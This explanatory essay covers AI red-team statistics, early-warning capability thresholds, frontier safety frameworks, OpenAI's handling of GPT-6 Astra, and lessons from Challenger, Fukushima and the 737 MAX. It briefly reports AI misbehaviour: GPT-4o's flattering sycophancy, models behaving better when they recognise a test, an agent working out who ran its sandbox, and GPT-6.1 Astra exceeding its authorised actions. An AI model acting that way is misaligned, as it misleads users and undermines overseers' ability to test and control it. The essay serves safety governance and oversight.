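A thousand test runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. Over a million uses, that rate would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests can't establish that. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take three million runs without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If a team writes 50 attacks and runs each one 20 times, it has a thousand runs but perhaps little more than 50 separate pieces of evidence. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this by dividing the total number of runs, n, by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per attack and r measures how similar the results of the same attack are, from 0 (no more similar than those of different attacks) to 1 (always identical).

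| Resemblance (r) | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound on failure rate (%) | Failures allowed in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.87 | 8,700 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.15 | 31,500 |
| 1 | 50 | 6 | 60,000 |

When every run is clean, the team can't measure r from the results and has to assume a value. Automated auditors such as Petri, which Anthropic's researchers used to check their fixes, make extra runs easy. But attacks from one model will probably resemble each other more than attacks from people with different backgrounds.

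Even a good bound applies only to uses that resemble the trials. Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, and an attacker who finds one that works can pass it to thousands of others. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test, and AISI has already seen an agent work out who was running its sandbox. But a single reproducible failure proves that the failure is possible, so red teams are much better at finding problems than at certifying that none exist.

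The time available for testing limits how low a failure rate a company can establish. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra in Zero Energy took 15.4 hours. If a company can run 50 such tests at once, it can finish about 500 in a week. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6 percent. In four weeks the company can finish about 2,150 tests, which lowers the bound to 0.14 percent if none fails. Cutting the testing period from four weeks to one therefore more than quadruples the bound.

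Human testers may lose even more. If it takes four working days to learn a new system, a tester with twenty days has sixteen left to attack it, while a tester with five days has one. Some work has to start before the model exists, because a test as hard as Zero Energy takes months to build. The schedule also needs time after testing for engineers to fix the problems and for testers to try again. If testers find a serious fault on the last day, managers can only postpone the launch or release the model with the fault.

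### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

More trials would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, because the trials measured the wrong thing. OpenAI used internal and external red teams for frontier models and for products that brought new risks, but this release was one of a series of updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and the company expected it to be fairly subtle. The people who had doubts were model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for model behaviour well and spent time talking to each new version before launch.

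The testers did not report sycophancy by name, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. User data from an A/B test outweighed their doubts. The test gave the new version to a small number of users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which version they preferred side by side, and how they used it.

The update's training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to please people in the moment would also do well in the A/B test. In its first account, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

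The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had tests for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. The company considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it and later called that decision "the wrong call". The episode shows that sincere dissent, like the testers', may make people reconsider a decision without changing it.

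OpenAI then promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give hands-on testing more weight, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

The promise doesn't specify how strong an impression has to be. Someone will probably feel uneasy about almost any new version, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt that way about updates that turned out fine. A company could instead use an impression as a reason to measure something. For instance, if two testers separately record a similar worry, the company could delay the launch until someone has written a test for it.

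### Signs of a red team kept for show

Gerber thinks "red team" has become more of a brand than a practice. She cites a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society, which observed that organisations often use red teams "for optics". Outsiders can rarely judge the quality of the testing, but employees and board members can check a few simpler things.

The date when testers first get the model matters. The Defense Science Board found that organisations too often called in a red team only after major problems had appeared or after they had spent too much to change course cheaply. If a company has already announced a launch date when testing begins, any serious finding will lead to an argument about the schedule. The Board also warned that a heavy-handed team can kill a promising idea by attacking it too early, but a model weeks from release is well past that stage.

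It is harder to notice when a red team's scope is too narrow, because the team may be busy and skilful within it. According to Gerber, many American military commands kept the cells that imitate an enemy but closed the standing teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning. A plan can do well in a war game and still rest on a false assumption about an ally. An AI company has the same problem if its testers may attack the model freely but may not ask who responds to the monitor's alerts. It also has this problem if it tests only for malicious users, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed.

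People disagree about how much power a red team should have over a release. The Defense Science Board wanted leaders to consider a red team's findings seriously but didn't think they had to accept them. A team with a veto might be pressured to find nothing, or might block releases over trivial faults because nobody blames it for delays. But a team that can only advise depends on leaders who will listen patiently, which Israel's devil's-advocate office didn't have. A reasonable compromise is to hold a release after a serious finding until a named executive accepts the risk in writing. The company's board can then ask which releases the red team has delayed. If the team has reported serious faults for two years without delaying any release, it probably has no real power.

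The log of findings is the easiest thing to check. Each entry should have an owner, a deadline and either a retested fix or a written reason for leaving the fault alone. If the same weakness turns up before three launches in a row and nobody has been assigned to it, the company is paying people to find problems that it then leaves for customers to run into.

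## Setting early-warning thresholds and tying them to action

If a company hasn't agreed how to respond to a serious fault, testers can report one and still lose the argument over whether to launch. An early-warning threshold lets the company settle part of that argument before anyone has a launch date to protect.

Suppose a company worries that its models will learn to break into well-defended networks without human help. It measures this danger by the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. It sets an alert level below the length it considers dangerous and tests its models every three months. The required safeguard is a monitor that can stop an agent mid-attack. One executive decides whether a model has passed the alert level and whether the monitor works well enough. If a company leaves out any of these parts, its threshold may never change what anyone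 does.

### How three companies fill in the parts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A danger qualifies only if it could cause severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The threat must also be new, with a plausible route to the harm and a way to measure the capability behind it, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to repair.

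These criteria keep the list short, but they also exclude dangers that nobody can measure well. OpenAI puts several of these into "research categories", including a model's ability to carry out a long attack without direction and its tendency to undermine safeguards, and promises to develop better tests for them. It dropped persuasion from the framework altogether in April 2025 and now handles it through its usage policies and rules for model behaviour. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September.

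OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of the three dangers it tracks. A model reaches High for hacking if it removes existing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, found the definition of High vague and the bar for Critical extremely high. It also pointed out that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work.

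OpenAI first measures capability with automated tests, for which it sets warning scores in advance, and then with slower investigations such as expert red teaming. It ties the tests to launches rather than to regular intervals, although it may also test a model during development if its forecasts suggest a danger at that stage. In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning. It also wanted the tests to give a warning before a model reached a dangerous level, which makes this framework the closest of the three to an early-warning system. Testing at regular intervals is safer when a model could do harm inside the company, since employees may use it for months before launch.

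At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards before release and security controls during development. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, but it doesn't list any for hacking. It promises only to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough. Until a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a broader promise to stop. Under the current version, 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic assesses dangers in Risk Reports and lists planned safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

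At OpenAI, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published in April 2025, noted that the framework doesn't name the group's members. A former employee told Obsolete that even insiders struggled to find out which safety promises OpenAI had made, whether it had kept them and who was responsible. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

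### Calculating an alert level

An alert threshold has to leave enough time to build the safeguard. It also has to allow for the gap between tests, because models may cross the threshold the day after one test and go unnoticed until the next. If a company tests every 3 months and needs 6 months to build a monitor, it has to set the threshold at a level it expects models to reach 9 months before they become dangerous.

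At AISI's November 2025 estimate, task lengths double every 8 months, so 9 months is 1.125 doublings. Nine months before the danger, models can therefore complete tasks about 46 percent as long as the dangerous ones, since 1 ÷ 2^1.125 is 0.46. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, the same 9 months is 1.91 doublings, and the alert belongs at about 27 percent. In general,

alert level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((testing interval + lead time) ÷ doubling time).

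If the company considers eight-hour tasks dangerous, the shorter doubling time lowers its alert threshold from about 3 hours 40 minutes to about 2 hours 7 minutes.

| Testing interval (months) | Lead time (months) | Alert level if doubling takes 8 months (% of dangerous length) | Alert level if doubling takes 4.7 months (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 55 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 46 | 27 |
| 6 | 6 | 35 | 17 |
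| 3 | 12 | 27 | 11 |

More frequent testing is often the easiest improvement. A company that tests monthly instead of quarterly gains two months of warning, and it might struggle to shorten the building work by that much. If a safeguard takes a year to build, models may have already passed the right alert level before the company adopted the warning system, in which case the company should start building immediately.

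The formula assumes steady progress and accurate tests. A single new model can pass the alert level and the dangerous level at once, and two models in 2026 were well above AISI's trends. Tests also tend to understate ability, because users may later find better ways to get results from the same model. For this reason, OpenAI treats its one-time measurements as a lower bound. If a model's real ability is one and a half times what the test shows, an alert meant for 27 percent has to be set at about 18 percent.

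### False alarms

A lower alert level makes false alarms more likely, in which the company prepares for a danger that comes late or never. Suppose the company sets its alert at 27 percent, and progress then slows so that doubling takes 8 months again. The danger arrives about 15 months after models pass the alert level. The monitor is ready within 9 months, so it goes unused for about 6 months or more.

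The opposite mistake is worse. If the company sets the alert at 46 percent and doubling turns out to take 4.7 months, the model becomes dangerous only about 5.3 months after the alert. The company could then spend 3.7 months with a dangerous model and no monitor.

Companies can also waste less on false alarms by starting with a modest response. At the alert level, managers might assign engineers, reserve compute and book outside testers, saving more disruptive steps, such as stopping a training run, for the dangerous level. OpenAI follows this pattern for models that can help with AI research. It rates a model High if the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI writes that by then it will need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that the Critical level demands. Yet the only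 safeguard it lists for the High level is a set of security controls, so a manager could meet the requirement without funding any of the research.

A false alarm can also harm people outside the company. When a company limits a model's hacking skills, it blocks some security staff who would have used the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. If the model was never dangerous, they lose that help with no gain in safety. After too many false alarms, employees may also ignore the next one, as happened with warnings from Israel's devil's-advocate office.

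### When a test can't rule the danger out

If a model solves every problem in a test, the company learns only that the model's ability is at least as great as the hardest problem requires. This happened to OpenAI when GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

OpenAI also had reason to distrust the score because the model might have seen the flaws during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. All 20 were disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which the test did not require. Experts then gave Astra a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and built an attack that took over a computer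 when the browser opened a file.

A company needs a rule for the period before such evidence comes in. The safest rule is to treat the threshold as crossed until a harder test shows otherwise. This shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue and gives them a reason to fund harder tests. Harder tests also have a lead time, as Zero Energy did, so a company should order the next one while the current one is still difficult for its models.

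### OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply such a rule in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had decided the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

The safeguards were not ready. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that the company was moving safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first.

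Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. It had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it paused only the work that fell short of the new requirements. In its defence, "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that Astra was Critical, and the company was writing those requirements at the time. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

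OpenAI had about six months' warning. In February it released the first model it treated as High for hacking, and in August it could no longer rule out Critical. It improved its safeguards against hacking with each launch in between. If reaching High had also required someone to write the Critical standard, OpenAI could have had it ready in August.

OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it monitors. The Hugging Face break-in also led to the pause and the monitoring, so the threshold alone doesn't account for the delays and added compute.

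On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated a model, Astra, Critical for the first time. It now considered its safeguards sufficient for release, 25 days after its first warning, and began the release two days later. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For requests that get past the model, OpenAI relies on other layers, such as closer monitoring of suspicious accounts and software that screens conversations. OpenAI itself judged that these safeguards were enough, and the critic of its framework had objected in 2025 that the company left it very unclear how much assurance would suffice.

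At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities, with more defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted the limits would block some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security. It planned to adjust the monitors as it learned which interruptions were unnecessary.

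### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites Astra as an example of how the company holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

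OpenAI hasn't said what it lost through the delay beyond the planned October release. The missing safeguard was the model's own good behaviour, which engineers can't simply add at the end as they might add a filter. The decision also depended on what the model tended to do, whereas the Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern what a model can do. OpenAI hasn't published the rate of unauthorised actions it would accept, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

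OpenAI has since added more points at which it can stop. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. In September it proposed going further. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes to develop this documentation into safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965.

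*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises most existing work on AI safety cases for starting too late. Proponents of safety cases mainly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. OpenAI's proposal answers some of this criticism because it applies during training. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which people fill in a safety case to approve a decision they have already made. A company can reduce that risk by recording which training runs it changed or stopped because of the documentation.

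### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment in its original form. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

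In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that after more than two years with the policy, it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. These aims explain the new Risk Reports better than they explain why the company dropped its promise. The stronger argument for dropping it is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous models from less careful developers.

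OpenAI's framework has a related exception that lets the company lower its own requirements if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The exception therefore applies only if a rival's safeguards are weaker than OpenAI's, whereas Anthropic's new policy, as Semafor describes it, allows an exception when a rival has merely kept up.

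*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives the rewrite qualified support. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's new reports and plans. Eleven companies adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first, so others might well copy its retreat.

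The old promise also encouraged early work on safeguards, and being honest about constraints doesn't replace that incentive. A company that expects to stop if its safeguards are late has a strong commercial reason to start building them early. That reason is much weaker if the company will continue anyway, so the work is easier to postpone.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap could restore some of that pressure, because it contains goals that Anthropic can visibly miss. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects, which it calls "moonshot R&D", and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects now under way. Cyert and March's theory suggests that such targets help. But launching projects and finishing a report are early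 steps that Anthropic could complete without putting a new safeguard in place. The most useful goals would specify a working safeguard, a date, and the level of capability the safeguard has to be ready for.

Anthropic can still choose to slow down. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as reversing roles, with OpenAI delaying Astra while Anthropic, long the more publicly cautious of the two, maintained that its commitment to safety hadn't changed. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incidents. A voluntary delay may do as much good as a promised one, but staff can't plan around it, and outsiders can't predict when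 the company will delay again.

### Thresholds that several companies share

A shared threshold would ease the competitive problem, because a company that stopped at it would know that its rivals had to stop there too. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to InfoCom, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. Society could raise the limits as safety techniques improved. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, because it finds that monitoring gets harder as models improve. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

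OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a model can't max it out as easily as Astra maxed out ExploitBench. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

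## Acting on warnings: what disasters in other industries show

Thresholds suit dangers that a company can measure, but many warnings are less clear-cut, such as a memo from an engineer who has incomplete data and wants to delay something expensive. Investigators of several famous disasters have reconstructed who received such warnings beforehand and why those people did not act.

### Challenger

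The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced warnings about the joint back more than eight years. The table lists some of them.

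| Date | Warning | Recipient | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1978 and January 1979 | Marshall engineers objected to the joint design, warning in the first memo of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure" | Marshall's chief engineer for the rocket motor | Investigators found no reply |
| July 1985 | Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote that the company could lose a flight unless it dedicated a team to the problem | Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering | Lund announced a task force in August |
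| October 1985 | Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays to the task force | Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director for the project | In December McDonald asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, reportedly because Marshall wanted this |
| 27 January 1986 | Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C) | Marshall managers, including Stanley Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy | They disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it |

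Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, had already set something like a threshold. In July 1985, after inspectors found a primary O-ring that had never sealed, he made the problem a formal constraint on later launches. He then waived the constraint six times in a row. The senior officials who approved launches apparently never learned of it.

The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended a minimum launch temperature of 53°F because no shuttle had flown with colder O-rings. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. One of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company changed its recommendation. Lund later testified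 that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly, but that night he found himself trying, without success, to prove that the motor would fail.

The engineers had a stronger case than they knew. When managers compared temperatures, they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern, because damage had occurred at both warm and cool temperatures. The Presidential Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the cutoff was chosen afterwards. Anyone at Thiokol or NASA could have made the same comparison before the launch.

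When the sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch as a case of misconduct, she expected to find calculating managers who broke the rules under pressure. Instead, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the archives showed people consistently following NASA's decision-making structure. After each flight, engineers tried to fix whatever had gone wrong. As the shuttle kept returning, NASA came to see the remaining risk as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her publisher, the University of Chicago Press, describes it as people slowly reclassifying circumstances from "not okay" to "okay".

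Mulloy's testimony partly fits her account. He thought the argument with Thiokol belonged at his own level and broke no launch rule, so he did not tell the shuttle programme's manager about it. But NASA's procedures did require Marshall to report launch constraints to that manager's level, so people were not following all of the rules.

In Bazerman and Watkins's terms, the engineers had recognised the danger, but their employers did not give it priority. Ebeling complained that only eight to ten engineers were really committed to the task force, while people in other departments resisted its requests. Mobilisation also failed on the final night, when Reinartz decided not to pass the objection up to the programme's manager. That manager, the launch director and two other senior officials told the Presidential Commission that they had not known about it.

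NASA repeated much of this with Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003 after insulating foam from its fuel tank struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10 percent of the flights with usable images. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers set a deadline for corrective action that fell after the next launch, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

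### Fukushima and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had the power to act on the warning about its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. It had designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the ground around the four reactors it later lost was 10 metres above the sea. In 2002 government seismologists warned that an earthquake could occur in the trench offshore. In 2008 TEPCO received an estimate that such an earthquake could send water to a height of 15.7 metres.

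According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, which reported in 2011 and 2012, engineers took the estimate to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, in June 2008. In July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the method behind the estimate, and to leave the plant's defences unchanged in the meantime. A seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years. Muto and his colleagues also doubted that such a wave would come, since historical records showed no earthquake of that kind off Fukushima.

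TEPCO gave the figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the site to as much as 15 metres above sea level and knocked out most of its backup power, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO had recognised the possibility of a large tsunami but given it too little priority. Commissioning a study was a reasonable response to a doubtful estimate, but the company could also have taken cheaper precautions while the experts worked. Although a seawall begun in July 2008 would not have been finished in time, engineers could probably have made doors watertight or moved some backup power uphill much sooner.

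Boeing had internal warnings about MCAS, new software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. In its final form, a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in 2020 that Boeing had not shared this result with its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure made the aircraft vulnerable, but Boeing kept the design.

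Kroll and colleagues attribute Boeing's conduct to business pressure. They note that Boeing cited the software's good record in a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety, although the MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots.

A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. In December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and in March 2019 a crash in Ethiopia killed another 157 people. Before the first crash, Boeing failed to recognise the danger because the test pilot's result did not change its assumption about how pilots would react. Between the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA knew of the danger, but neither gave it enough priority to ground the fleet.

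### Why a lucky escape reassures people

NASA grew more confident after damaged shuttles returned safely. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people generally respond to near-misses this way. In one experiment, participants judged a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on a spacecraft because time was short. Some read that the mission went well. Others read that a fault would have ruined it if the Sun had not happened to be in the right position, or that the same fault did ruin it. Participants rated the manager about the same after the near-miss as after the success, though he made the same decisions in every version.

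In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated vehicle on Mars and chose between driving through a dust storm and waiting. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group felt less at risk and was more willing to drive on, although its odds were no better. Nobody's life or career depended on the choice, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size at a real launch.

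When the odds of failure are unknown, surviving a risk can be evidence of safety, but only under similar conditions. Suppose that before the Challenger disaster an engineer thought the joint's failure rate was equally likely to be 1 in 10 flights or 1 in 1,000. After 24 flights without a disaster, the probability of the higher rate would fall from 50 percent to about 8 percent. But only 4 of those flights had joints at 63°F or colder, and all 4 came back with damage. If the engineer counted only those 4 flights, the probability would fall only to about 40 percent, so NASA's 24 successes were weak evidence that a cold-weather launch would be safe.

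### The warnings that came to nothing

These histories, like other inquiries into failed projects, leave out the warnings that managers ignored without harm. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recognized this problem when it discussed the physicist Richard Feynman, who had helped investigate Challenger and had compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. The board replied that the comparison was possible only in hindsight, because NASA had judged one launch at a time and had seen good flights follow worrying ones. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence. The court doubted that they could have foreseen the tsunami clearly enough to be obliged to shut down the plant.

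Looking only at disasters is much the same mistake the managers made with their temperature data, and it has the same remedy. An organisation can record serious objections, including those it overrules, as dated predictions and later check which were right.

Even a high rate of false alarms can be acceptable if each one causes only a short delay. On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, Thiokol initially thought NASA should wait until noon or later the next day. If only one such objection in fifty were right, NASA would have lost fifty half-days to save one shuttle and its crew. Mulloy was worried about a much longer delay, because a permanent 53°F limit might stop launches until April. The two sides were partly arguing about different decisions, and a one-day delay would have given them time to discuss the permanent rule.

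Successful preparation is hard to evaluate because the harm never appears. Many older computers stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. In 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that American governments and businesses would spend about $100 billion on repairs. Few serious failures followed in the new year. In 2005 the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending was wasteful, noting that countries that had done far less had also fared well. Defenders of the repairs reply that many of those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already fixed. Some remaining faults did cause harm. In Sheffield, a laboratory computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

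Nobody can rerun 1 January 2000 without the repairs to see what would have failed. The best available evidence comes from earlier tests, in which engineers set clocks forward on test systems to see what broke. An AI company can collect similar evidence by logging what its safeguards block and occasionally testing an isolated system without them. The year-2000 work also had an unusual advantage, a deadline that everyone knew and nobody could postpone.

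The value of preparing is easier to see at the Tokai nuclear plant, south of Fukushima. After the local government raised its tsunami estimate in 2007, the plant's owner raised the wall protecting its seawater pumps from 4.9 metres to 6.1 metres. That work might also have looked like a waste of money if no tsunami had come. The tsunami of 2011 reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got through an unfinished part of the wall and disabled one pump, but the others kept working.

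### Procedures for handling a warning

Researchers have studied organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, which they call high-reliability organisations. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are standard examples. Researchers chose them for their good records, so this evidence has its own selection problem, but it is useful alongside evidence from disasters.

A serious warning should go to a named person who can stop the activity. Ebeling believed that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seal. When investigators asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Kroll and colleagues report that high-reliability organisations spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who is accountable for decisions. An AI company can do this by naming one executive, and a deputy for nights and weekends, for each kind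 of danger.

The recipient should also have to answer by a fixed date. Marshall's engineers waited a year after their first memo and then sent another. Research on high-reliability organisations supports this rule less directly than it supports the others, though it does find that these organisations treat small irregularities as needing attention.

A deadline can also backfire, as one did at NASA. In December 1985, Marshall wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more, so Thiokol asked to close the O-ring problem while its task force was still looking for a solution. A Thiokol engineer told the Presidential Commission that he made the request "because I was asked to do it." The deadline should be for deciding what to do about a problem, and the problem should stay on the list until someone has fixed it.

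People who want to continue should have to show that it is safe. Lund's testimony shows how easily this burden can shift during a single phone call. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme assigns the burden in advance by requiring documentary evidence that work on a submarine's hull meets the standard. The Navy told Congress in 2003 that it had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the year SUBSAFE began. Kroll and colleagues count one accidental loss since then among the ships the programme covered, the USS Scorpion, which was lost after the Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE doesn't explain the whole decline in losses.

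No one can prove that a launch is perfectly safe, so the organisation has to decide how much evidence is enough. On the night before Challenger's launch, McDonald suggested a workable standard of flying only in conditions for which engineers had qualified the motor. An AI company might similarly give an agent access only to tools and networks that its monitoring tests covered.

Junior staff need the authority to stop work when there is no time to persuade anyone. In a 1987 study of American aircraft carriers, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts found that even the lowest-ranking person on deck could suspend flight operations, and had a duty to do so if they saw danger. Kroll and colleagues write that training that helps crews overcome hierarchy can also substantially improve safety, but that an override will stand only if the organisation has already decided to accept short-term losses.

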